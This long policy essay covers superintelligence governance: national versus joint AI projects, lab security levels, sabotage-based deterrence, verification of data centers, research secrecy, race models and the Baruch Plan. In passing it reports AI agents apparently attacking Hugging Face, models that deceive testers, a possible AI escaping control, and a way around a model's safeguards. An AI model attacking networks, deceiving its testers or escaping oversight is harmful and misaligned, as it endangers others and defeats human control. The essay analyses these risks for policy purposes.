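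They would have the Energy Department oversee the project because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. Most of the officials and specialists they consulted thought the government would run such a project badly day to day, so AI companies would do the technical work. The project would cost more than the $300 billion that big cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Private investors would pay for much of it in return for a share of profits from any model the project could safely sell, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

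Harris and Harris want the project to start slowing China's AI work through "offensive operations" on the first day. They also think that until the labs are secure, American progress helps China as much as it helps the United States, so security has to come before faster research. They hope better intelligence on Chinese progress would give Washington the option of not building superintelligence if it seemed uncontrollable.

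They report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China seriously. Any deal would have to work without trust, for example through tamper-proof monitoring built into chips, which they consider years away. They still want the project to help develop that technology, so even this plan includes some work that a coordination roadmap needs.

### RAND's five security levels

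*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, defines the five levels usually used to measure a lab's security. Higher levels correspond to more capable attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
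| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network. Staff routinely inspect devices, and the hardware blocks most communication. Engineers must also formally verify that key components do only what their designers intended. Harris and Harris think a superintelligence project would need at least this much security. They note that the RAND levels cover theft but not attacks meant to destroy a site.

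The staff would face scrutiny like that applied to nuclear weapons work. Investigators would ask where their relatives live and where they have traveled, monitor their communications and sometimes examine their personal phones. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The brothers worry that Beijing can threaten researchers' relatives in China, including relatives of some American citizens. They would expand an existing program that lets national laboratories employ foreigners who can't get a full security clearance, rather than exclude everyone with such ties.

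The data centers would probably have to be new, since several teams that studied converting existing ones have tentatively concluded that it cannot be done. Computers give off electromagnetic signals that spies can read from a distance, so designers would keep the servers away from the walls and shield the most sensitive equipment. Harris and Harris favor remote sites, which are harder to watch and where an attack would harm fewer people.

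Suppliers may be the hardest part to secure. One Taiwanese company, Aspeed, makes about 70 percent of the small controllers that monitor servers even when the main machine is off, and whoever compromises one gains privileged access to the server. Some data center components have no supplier outside China. A former intelligence official said the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mining of its materials to its final installation.

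An AI security expert estimated that labs would need 18 months to two years and a "massive investment" just to reach SL4. A former Israeli cyber operative called SL5 "really hard." Harris and Harris accept that too much security could also lead to losing the race, because it slows researchers down.

### Proposals for a shared project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis in 2023, proposes that governments create the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban such work everywhere else, but developers of narrow systems could continue. The consortium would be highly secure, put safety first and share the benefits among its members. Hausenloy and his coauthors set aside whether governments would agree to this. Whether China joined would be crucial, because the ban would fail if a country with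 strong labs stayed outside and nobody could stop it.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a model in which one country can keep control at first. Intelsat was the consortium that the United States and a small group of mostly allied countries founded in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes. Major decisions needed the largest member's share plus another 12.5 points, so the United States could block any of them but couldn't pass one alone. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 tied each country's share to its use of the system and capped any one member at 40 percent of the votes.

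The United States therefore controlled the project at first, and its control loosened as the project grew. A government that wants a lead would give up much less this way than by handing over half the votes on the first day. MacAskill developed the idea further in a 2026 series of research notes on an international AGI project. He would start with the United States, close allies and countries that are essential to making chips, and leave Washington a slim majority.

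A rival may also stay out of a joint project, as the Soviet Union did with Intelsat, setting up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. The People's Republic of China joined Intelsat in 1977, after its relations with Washington had improved. Staying out of a project to build superintelligence might look to Beijing like accepting permanent weakness, whereas staying out of a telephone network was only inconvenient. Beijing would probably see the joint project as an American one with foreign shareholders, and race or attack for the same reasons it would against a purely national one.

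Voting rules matter only if a member can enforce them against whoever holds the model's weights. Suppose the project encrypts the weights and splits the key into five parts, any four of which unlock the model. If Washington and Beijing hold two parts each and a neutral body holds the fifth, neither government can run the model without the other. If three parts are enough, either government can run it with the neutral body's help, which prevents a deadlock but makes that body a target for bribery and threats.

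Such a key protects the weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and a host government with soldiers in the building could try to copy them then. Members could reduce this risk by putting the site in a country too weak to keep the model for itself, but that country would be less able to defend the site. Giving each major member a complete copy would remove the danger of seizure but let any of them leave with the model.

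### Where the two designs clash

A national project would first turn away Chinese researchers, whom a joint project with China would have to hire. A joint project among allies would be easier to staff, since some allies already share intelligence and can vouch for each other's employees. Hiring Chinese researchers would require rules that both governments accepted, and China's security services would have the same fears about their best scientists working alongside Americans. Strict vetting might also do damage early, because foreign researchers who left an American project could take their knowledge to Chinese labs and shrink the American lead.

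Inspection is a more technical problem. An SL5 site has to restrict nearly every device and connection that an inspector might want to use. Some standards for blocking electromagnetic spying are classified, so an inspector who studied the shielding could learn how to get around it. Even a power meter might reveal secrets. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone. A treaty could limit inspectors to hourly totals of power use, which would presumably reveal much less, but inspectors would also learn less about what the site was doing.

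Katzke and Futerman, and the experts whom Harris and Harris consulted, thought that a closed site's demand for electricity would give it away. Beijing would therefore know that the project existed and roughly how large it was, but not how close it was to success. Having to guess could make Chinese leaders more likely to attack preemptively.

Merging the labs would let inspectors deal with one management instead of several competing ones, but it would also create a single organization that a president, a faction or a dishonest director could seize. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought share Marsh's worry about concentrated power and tentatively conclude that centralizing would be a mistake. They add that centralizing might push China to speed up and that the effect on security is unclear.

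Harris and Harris also worry that a political appointee in charge of the project could become more powerful than any leader in history. They want several leaders to approve major decisions, and they want overseers to talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on managers. These checks would all be within one government. Foreign partners would have stronger reasons to object to a takeover, but they would need a way to stop it, such as a share of the key.

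Offensive operations are the hardest part of the Gladstone plan to reconcile with a joint project. Washington can loosen vetting or admit inspectors later, but a project that had spent years breaking into Chinese labs would have trouble becoming their partner. Its staff would know China's weaknesses, and Beijing would have little reason to believe that the attacks had stopped. To keep a joint project possible, American leaders would do better to leave any sabotage to a separate agency and use it rarely, if at all.

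### What a joint project could inherit

A joint project would need excellent security even more than a national one. Each member's spies would have a legitimate reason to be on site, so the defenses would have to work against members as well as outsiders. A national project's isolated networks, encrypted storage and tamper-resistant chips would also be useful in a joint one.

Trusted suppliers would be harder to carry over to a joint project. Harris and Harris want components that are made in America or that the Pentagon would trust with classified work, and Beijing would distrust them for the same reason. Formal verification is more useful because both sides can check a mathematical proof, whoever wrote it. They would still have to confirm that the finished components matched the verified design, perhaps by taking apart random samples together.

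If builders can't add SL5 security to a finished data center, they may also find it difficult to add inspection later. An American project could plan for inspection from the start by including a separate room for monitoring equipment, recording the origin of every component and keeping classified defenses away from the areas foreign inspectors would need to see. These steps wouldn't commit Washington to inviting inspectors, but would let it do so later without rebuilding the site. American auditors could use the monitoring equipment in the meantime.

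Genesis could test a joint project on a small scale with allies, since Trump's order already allows international scientific collaboration and Gil talks about sharing the mission's computing tools with partners abroad. A shared fusion model would carry much less risk than a shared general-purpose one. Allied governments could use it to practice dividing keys, clearing foreign staff and settling disputes over who may run what. They would discover some practical problems before the stakes were high, though they wouldn't learn how Beijing would behave as a partner.

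### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals who feared either an American victory or an American accident would try to sabotage it. A rival could start by spying, then secretly degrade training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling systems with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data center. If every state understands this, none should expect to win by racing, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

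Hendrycks and his coauthors want the great powers to explain to each other how a conflict over AI would escalate, build data centers far from cities and allow AI-assisted inspections that could protect commercial secrets. They also want countries to secure chips and model weights against terrorists and other rogue groups. Their strategy therefore requires a fair amount of lab hardening, and it allows competition over chips and military AI. It becomes unstable if one country protects its data centers so well that no rival can disable them. That country could then race without fear of sabotage, so others would be tempted to attack before its defenses were finished. The 1972 ABM Treaty limited missile defenses for the same reason.

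Harris and Harris provide some evidence that sabotage would be easy. A special forces operator told them he could disable a $2 billion data center with less than $20,000 of equipment, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. But they also say a few hundred thousand dollars would fix the weakness, and any sensible owner would pay that. Rivals would then need more expensive and more violent methods. Ordinary precautions could therefore leave the threat of sabotage intact while making any attack more likely to start a war.

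In principle, a state could guard its model weights against theft at SL5 while leaving its data center's power and cooling exposed to attack. Harris and Harris credit Hendrycks with observing that, if each country only wants to prevent the other from reaching superintelligence, an attack on a data center would stop work without destroying the model, since its owner could keep the weights safe elsewhere. This arrangement would not work in a race, because the owner of a wrecked site would either fall behind or move to a less secure one, where spies could take the weights.

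SL5 still conflicts with deterrence, because a rival has to know when to act. Much of that knowledge would come from spies inside labs, whom SL5 is designed to keep out. If labs were fully secure against theft, rivals would need another way to learn what the labs were doing, which brings back the need for inspectors.

Critics doubt that rivals can see enough of each other's AI work even now. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments might watch chips and data centers and miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. Peter Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A missile launch is unmistakable and the response would be devastating, but governments have not agreed which AI advance should trigger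 an attack, and nobody knows how much delay an attack would cause. Karl Mueller and two RAND colleagues objected soon after the strategy came out that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike first at something its rival is still building.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, since a serious chance of sabotage can deter a government. They want to focus on AI systems that do AI research with little human help, which they regard as the most dangerous step and expect to need a great deal of computing power. They add that states could clarify the boundaries through talks, and that an attacker could strike again if the first attempt caused too short a delay.

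Their reply is strongest against the demand for a precise trigger, because vague threats have often made states cautious. It is weaker on visibility. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. If a lab can be that slow to understand its own systems, a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge them. This makes the case for inspections stronger than the case for relying on spies.

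A government that followed MAIM would spend heavily to protect model weights but harden the power supply only enough to stop terrorists. It would then have to explain to the public why China could still disable the country's most valuable data center. Each president would face pressure to add a little more protection, and Beijing would have to judge whether each addition was meant to stop terrorists or China.

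## Classifying AI research or opening it to rivals

Governments often refuse to admit inspectors because inspectors learn more about a country than whether it is keeping its promises. The United States faced this problem with nuclear weapons after 1945. It passed a sweeping secrecy law, but it also published a history of the Manhattan Project, took part in an international scientific conference and, in 1988, measured a Soviet nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. AI developers and governments now face similar choices. American companies have stopped publishing many of their training methods, and in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. Such secrecy can protect a lead, but it also hides information needed for an agreement.

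### What monitoring must reveal

Arms races cost both sides money that a deal could save, yet deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. Monitoring must make cheating risky enough that the monitored state would rather comply. But it must not expose so many of that state's weaknesses that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states don't reach a deal.

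Suppose a state would gain 30 by arming in secret and lose 70 if the other side caught it. Cheating has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches 30 percent. Suppose also that the deal is worth 20 to the monitoring state, and that each 10 points of detection gives it military secrets worth 4 if it breaks the deal. It will keep the deal as long as the chance of detection is no higher than 50 percent, so any level from 30 to 50 percent works. If each 10 points exposed secrets worth 8, the limit would fall to 25 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, and no deal would be possible. The full model is more flexible because the states can also divide the savings from peace to keep both in the deal.

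Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of failure is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him, but the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections of these sites, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

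Better procedures can reduce the trade-off. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The eventual treaty relied partly on a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

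### The same test for a data center

Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They failed to limit air forces because civilian factories could switch to military aircraft. A large AI data center is as hard to hide as a battleship, but its use is hard to check, as with an aircraft factory, because a forbidden training run can look much like a permitted one from outside.

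Scher and colleagues think a site's power use, heat and network traffic would give clues, but reasonable assurance would probably also require cameras, monitoring devices in the chips and on-site inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven use on-site inspectors, but only four use devices built into the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), data centers can be inspected now, but audits designed to catch active deception are not yet feasible.

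Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country when civilian firms own the sites and play no role in its security. Most American AI data centers fit that description better than a Soviet missile plant did. Harris and Harris propose moving the work into a guarded national project. That would put military secrets and offensive cyber operations alongside the training runs, so an inspection would expose more.

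How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on its terms. Coe and Vaynman, like Aschenbrenner, think a cap on warheads is easier to maintain than a ban and so needs less monitoring. A shared ceiling on AI capabilities, as in the AI Futures Project's plan, should therefore need less intrusive checks than MIRI's halt. Wider restrictions can also be easier to check. If the interwar powers had banned all motor vehicles, inspectors would not have had to tell military trucks from civilian ones, but the economic cost would have been enormous. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for technologies with both military and civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman accept that this dilemma will probably defeat arms control for AI in general, but they think an agreement limited to superintelligence could work with imperfect monitoring.

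In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring data centers much as the factory sensor monitored missiles, with taps on every cable that carries information in or out of a computing cluster. The taps would record hashes, short codes that change if the data change but don't reveal the data. An auditor could later demand the data behind some of the codes, which would go to a facility that checks compliance while keeping the contents private. The team estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few engineers' pay for several months.

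The taps would help only at sites that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes automated reviews of the code that runs on monitored chips. These reviews would also protect secrets but, according to the paper, can't detect research in a small, hidden data center.

### What the nuclear powers gave away

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report explained the physics and described in general terms how the United States had produced uranium and plutonium for bombs, but it omitted the bomb's design and much of the chemistry and engineering. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report partly to limit scientists to discussing what it contained.

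The Soviet Union published a Russian translation in 1946. An early printing of the report had mentioned that fission byproducts could poison a reactor and stop the chain reaction. A later edition left this out, and the Soviets reportedly noticed the omission and concluded that the problem was important. Spies in the project gave Moscow much more detailed information, so it is hard to tell how much the report contributed to the first Soviet bomb in 1949.

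Congress chose a much stricter approach in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act made information secret by default if it concerned making nuclear weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel to generate power. People later described this "restricted data" as "born secret." The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress didn't permit close cooperation again until 1958. So the law did more immediate harm to an ally than to the Soviet Union, which already had much of the information.

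It's unclear how far such a law can restrict private citizens. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law violated freedom of the press.

By the mid-1950s the United States wanted to promote nuclear power abroad, and Congress had loosened the secrecy law. In August 1955, scientists from 73 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Americans brought a small working reactor. Soviet and Western physicists compared measurements that their governments had kept secret and found that many agreed closely, so some of the secrecy had protected information that both sides already had. But the conference also helped spread knowledge of how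 to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. India later used this kind of chemistry to extract the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from the fuel of a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The United States and the Soviet Union shared much less in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States hadn't ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from far away. They preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Moscow favored measuring earthquake-like waves from a distance, which is less intrusive.

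Each side agreed to let the other measure one test up close. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists measured one at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan on September 14. Cables near a bomb could pick up signals that reveal something about its design, so the rules provided for equipment to block those signals. The two countries signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

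Washington and Beijing could try something similar with AI before either agreed to limit it. Each government could train a published model in an ordinary commercial data center while a visiting team estimated the amount of computation from power use and network traffic. The visitors would learn how accurate their instruments were without seeing the host country's best methods. If the estimates were badly wrong, it would be useful to know that before anyone wrote a treaty that depended on them.

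*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expects governments to be less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI than on nuclear weapons because they give AI security a lower priority, though this could change as the dangers become more pressing. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that new leaders or social unrest can lead governments to take a calculated risk on intensive verification even when they expect cheating. The Soviet Union's change of mind about inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev seems to fit this argument, but negotiators who need an AI agreement by a particular year can't count on a similar change.

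### What AI companies keep secret

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Chinese companies have often been more open. DeepSeek, for example, published an account of how it trained its R1 reasoning model. Companies that keep their training methods secret still publish many safety tests, partly to persuade customers and governments that their models are safe.

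Under the executive order that governs classification, a president can't classify private AI research unless the government owns, produces or controls it. The government could gain control through contracts, and Aschenbrenner's merged project would bring the leading labs into such an arrangement. Otherwise, Congress would need to pass an AI law like the 1946 act.

Classification would work differently for AI than it did for the bomb. A country that learned how to enrich uranium still had to spend years building the plants, whereas a lab with enough chips could use a stolen training method almost at once. This makes secrecy more valuable to the leader while it lasts, but also gives rivals more reason to steal the method. Rendall and colleagues worry that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder to debate superintelligence publicly and to cooperate with China on safety research.

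### The order to cut off foreigners

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two are versions of the same model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic shut off both for everyone to ensure it complied.

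Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that the controls had until then applied mainly to hardware. But US export rules can also treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export.

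Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's own account, and it had just released the models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended putting national security first and wrote that some things mattered more than revenue. The company and the administration had already fallen out over military uses of its models, which makes the reasons for the order harder to judge. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, in September.

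The order applied to allies as well as rivals, much as the 1946 law did. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under the wording Anthropic described, the institute's foreign staff would have lost access to the model, as would Anthropic's own foreign safety researchers. A treaty inspector from China would also be denied access, so a government that wanted inspections would first have to write an exception.

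It also gave companies a reason to be less candid. After someone told the government about a possible weakness, the company had to withdraw two products within days of Fable's release. If that happened regularly, developers might test less thoroughly, or report fewer problems to Washington and to one another. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could protect a company that reports a weakness promptly and fixes it.

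### Sharing safety work without sharing capability

In 2023, OpenAI and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Participants suggested measures such as hotlines, incident reports, joint exercises and shared tests. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues argued in 2025 that geopolitical rivals could probably work together on verification methods and common safety protocols, but that some other kinds of safety research carried a greater risk of helping a rival.

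Incident reports are the easiest to share. A company can explain what an AI agent did, how staff noticed and how they stopped it without revealing how the company trained the model. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could carry such reports. They might reveal a new model's abilities, but if the agent hacked a network, the network's owner will often find out anyway.

Test methods are slightly harder to share. If developers have the exact questions, they can train a model to pass without making it safer. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may also contain dangerous information. Governments could publish the procedure and scoring rules but keep the questions secret. They could also practice testing on an older model whose weights are already public.

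A roadmap for a national lead most needs to protect model weights, followed closely by training methods, which may let a rival with enough computing power build an equally good model. A roadmap for international restraint needs inspectors to verify some facts about training, but rarely needs them to take away copies of the code.

Safety research is the difficult case because it can also make AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems with human judgments of their behavior, partly to get systems to pursue goals that are hard to specify. OpenAI later used this approach to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT. Classifying the method as a capability would have meant withholding one of the best-known tools for making AI behave as people want, but sharing it as safety research would have helped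 competitors make much more useful products.

So a label such as "safety" isn't enough to decide what to share. It is more useful to ask what a result would let the recipient do that it couldn't do before. A finding that a certain training method makes models deceive their testers mainly helps the rival avoid that method, while a method that makes models reliably complete long tasks could be worth billions of dollars. Many results will fall in between. The United States might still want China to have some of these, because an American lead in controlling AI offers limited protection if a Chinese system escapes control. A government that believed the main danger was a Chinese victory would share much less.

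If algorithms keep improving quickly, a year-old method gives a rival less advantage than a new one, so companies could publish some safety methods after a delay, once their own models have advanced. Delay works poorly when the rival is about to deploy a system that needs the fix. In that case, a company could share a warning about the problem immediately and the detailed method later.

### Whether rivals should know who is ahead

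Even harmless-looking information can affect how hard rivals race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can make up the difference by choosing less safety. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

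Enmity between the teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 2, the chance of disaster in the model is zero if nobody knows how capable any team is, 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if the teams also know each other's.

The leader takes more risk when it knows that its rival is close behind. If its lead in capability is 0.3, it won't choose a safety level above 0.3, because the other team would then have reason to cut corners and overtake it. But making capabilities public doesn't increase the risk in every race. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the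 trust needed for an agreement.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result further. Learning a rival's position can lead to a dangerous contest if the two are close, but it can also reveal that they are far apart and have less reason to compete. Keeping positions private is safer when a small lead makes victory much more likely, and making them public is safer otherwise. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, while Ding expects AI to spread too slowly for that, so they would have reason to disagree about publishing rivals' positions too.

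Being behind may itself encourage risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may behave differently from people playing a simplified game, but the finding is a reason to be careful about telling Beijing that it is losing.

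Rivals still have reason to show each other whether they are keeping a promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. If AI advances faster than safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A company may agree to slow down if it can respond when the other cheats, but hidden progress lets the cheater build a lead before the other company responds. For example, if safety research advances at half the companies' top speed and new models stay secret for six months, a cheater can gain a lead equal to three months of development at top speed.

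The effect of secrecy depends on how dangerous the technology is. In the model, when the risk is low, restraint fails however quickly each company learns what the other has built, because the gains from racing are too large. When the risk is high, restraint can survive any delay in learning this, because the companies fear a disaster enough to slow down anyway. Between these extremes, restraint can last only if each company learns soon enough. An outside evaluator who could see unreleased models would shorten the delay. In a model where firms decide when to stop, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the related result that slower information leads them to push the technology further. Fudenberg and Koh think the findings about pacing might also apply to the United States and China.

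Armstrong and colleagues focus on knowledge of who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh focus on whether anyone has broken a commitment to slow down. Before an agreement, two governments could exchange incident reports and test procedures without comparing their best systems. Once they had agreed to a limit, each would need prompt information about the other's unreleased models. Public tests already show roughly where most released American and Chinese models stand, so keeping the standings secret would mainly mean hiding the models that companies use internally, which are the ones that could break a limit without outsiders noticing.

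## The Baruch Plan of 1946, an offer made under monopoly

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations that June, proposing an international authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union answered five days later with its own plan. Both governments said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons, but Baruch wanted controls to be working before America gave up its bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed before anyone settled the controls. The talks failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

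### An authority to own the dangerous work

American officials were arguing about the order of steps before Baruch joined them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea of stages to Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research. In November 1945 he proposed that countries first share basic science, then accept UN inspections while exchanging more practical knowledge, and that the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses last. A month later the State Department loosened the plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one had finished.

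In January 1946 the UN created an Atomic Energy Commission, on terms that Moscow had helped to propose, and told it to work by "separate stages," each building confidence for the next. The founding resolution did not define the stages.

The most detailed American plan came in March, when Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. People call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report because David Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote it. They didn't think inspections alone could work, because plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all dangerous work itself. Any national plant doing such work would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have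 to judge whether it was peaceful, as they would with a data center.

The Authority would spread its reactors and factories among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, each major power would have some on its own territory and none would be helpless. The United States would hand over its facilities in phases and its bombs last. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

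### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and made its terms harsher. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules, whereas Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment." Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. He also left more of the mining to private industry than the report did.

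Baruch made surveying the world's uranium and thorium an early task for the Authority. According to his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full technical knowledge only after the control system was working and punishments were in place. Until countries ratified the treaty, the United States would disclose only what they needed to understand the proposal.

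Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, though the veto mattered little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch may have trapped himself by telling the public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise on it.

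### Two opposite timetables

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a draft treaty on June 19. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. The draft left inspection to be worked out later by committees under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of July, according to *Atomic Energy Control* in the same archive, Gromyko told delegates that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

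| Step | Baruch's timetable | Gromyko's timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Countries agree on the Authority's powers and punishments | Countries ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
| Early | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium; America can keep making bombs | Countries destroy all bombs within three months and pass criminal laws within six |
| Middle | The Authority takes over dangerous plants, in stages with no fixed dates | Committees work out exchanges of information and safeguards |
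| End | America stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares its know-how | A control system takes effect, subject to the veto |

Each timetable required the other side to take the first serious risk. The Soviet Union had no bombs, and its main protection was that Americans knew little about its mines, laboratories and progress. Baruch's survey would have covered every country, but in practice it would have exposed Soviet resources while the United States kept its bombs. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviets held only two cards, their technical progress and their uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages with little loss.

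The sequence Gromyko proposed put the risk on the Americans. They would have destroyed a known stockpile in return for a Soviet promise not to build bombs in secret, before anyone had a way to check that promise.

*Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, focused its first detailed attack on the plan's stages and asked why America could keep making bombs through most of the process. Baruch had already answered this in his speech, saying that no public would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb.

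### The vote in December

Documents from Stalin's archive, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Moscow made some concessions on inspection that autumn. On October 12, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On November 7, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

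Whether the ban or the controls should come first remained unsettled. The Commission's report to the Security Council called a ban essential to any control system but insufficient on its own, according to Gromyko's cable to Moscow (Wilson Center, 1946). On December 30 the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The American majority had little effect because the Soviets could veto the report in the Security Council.

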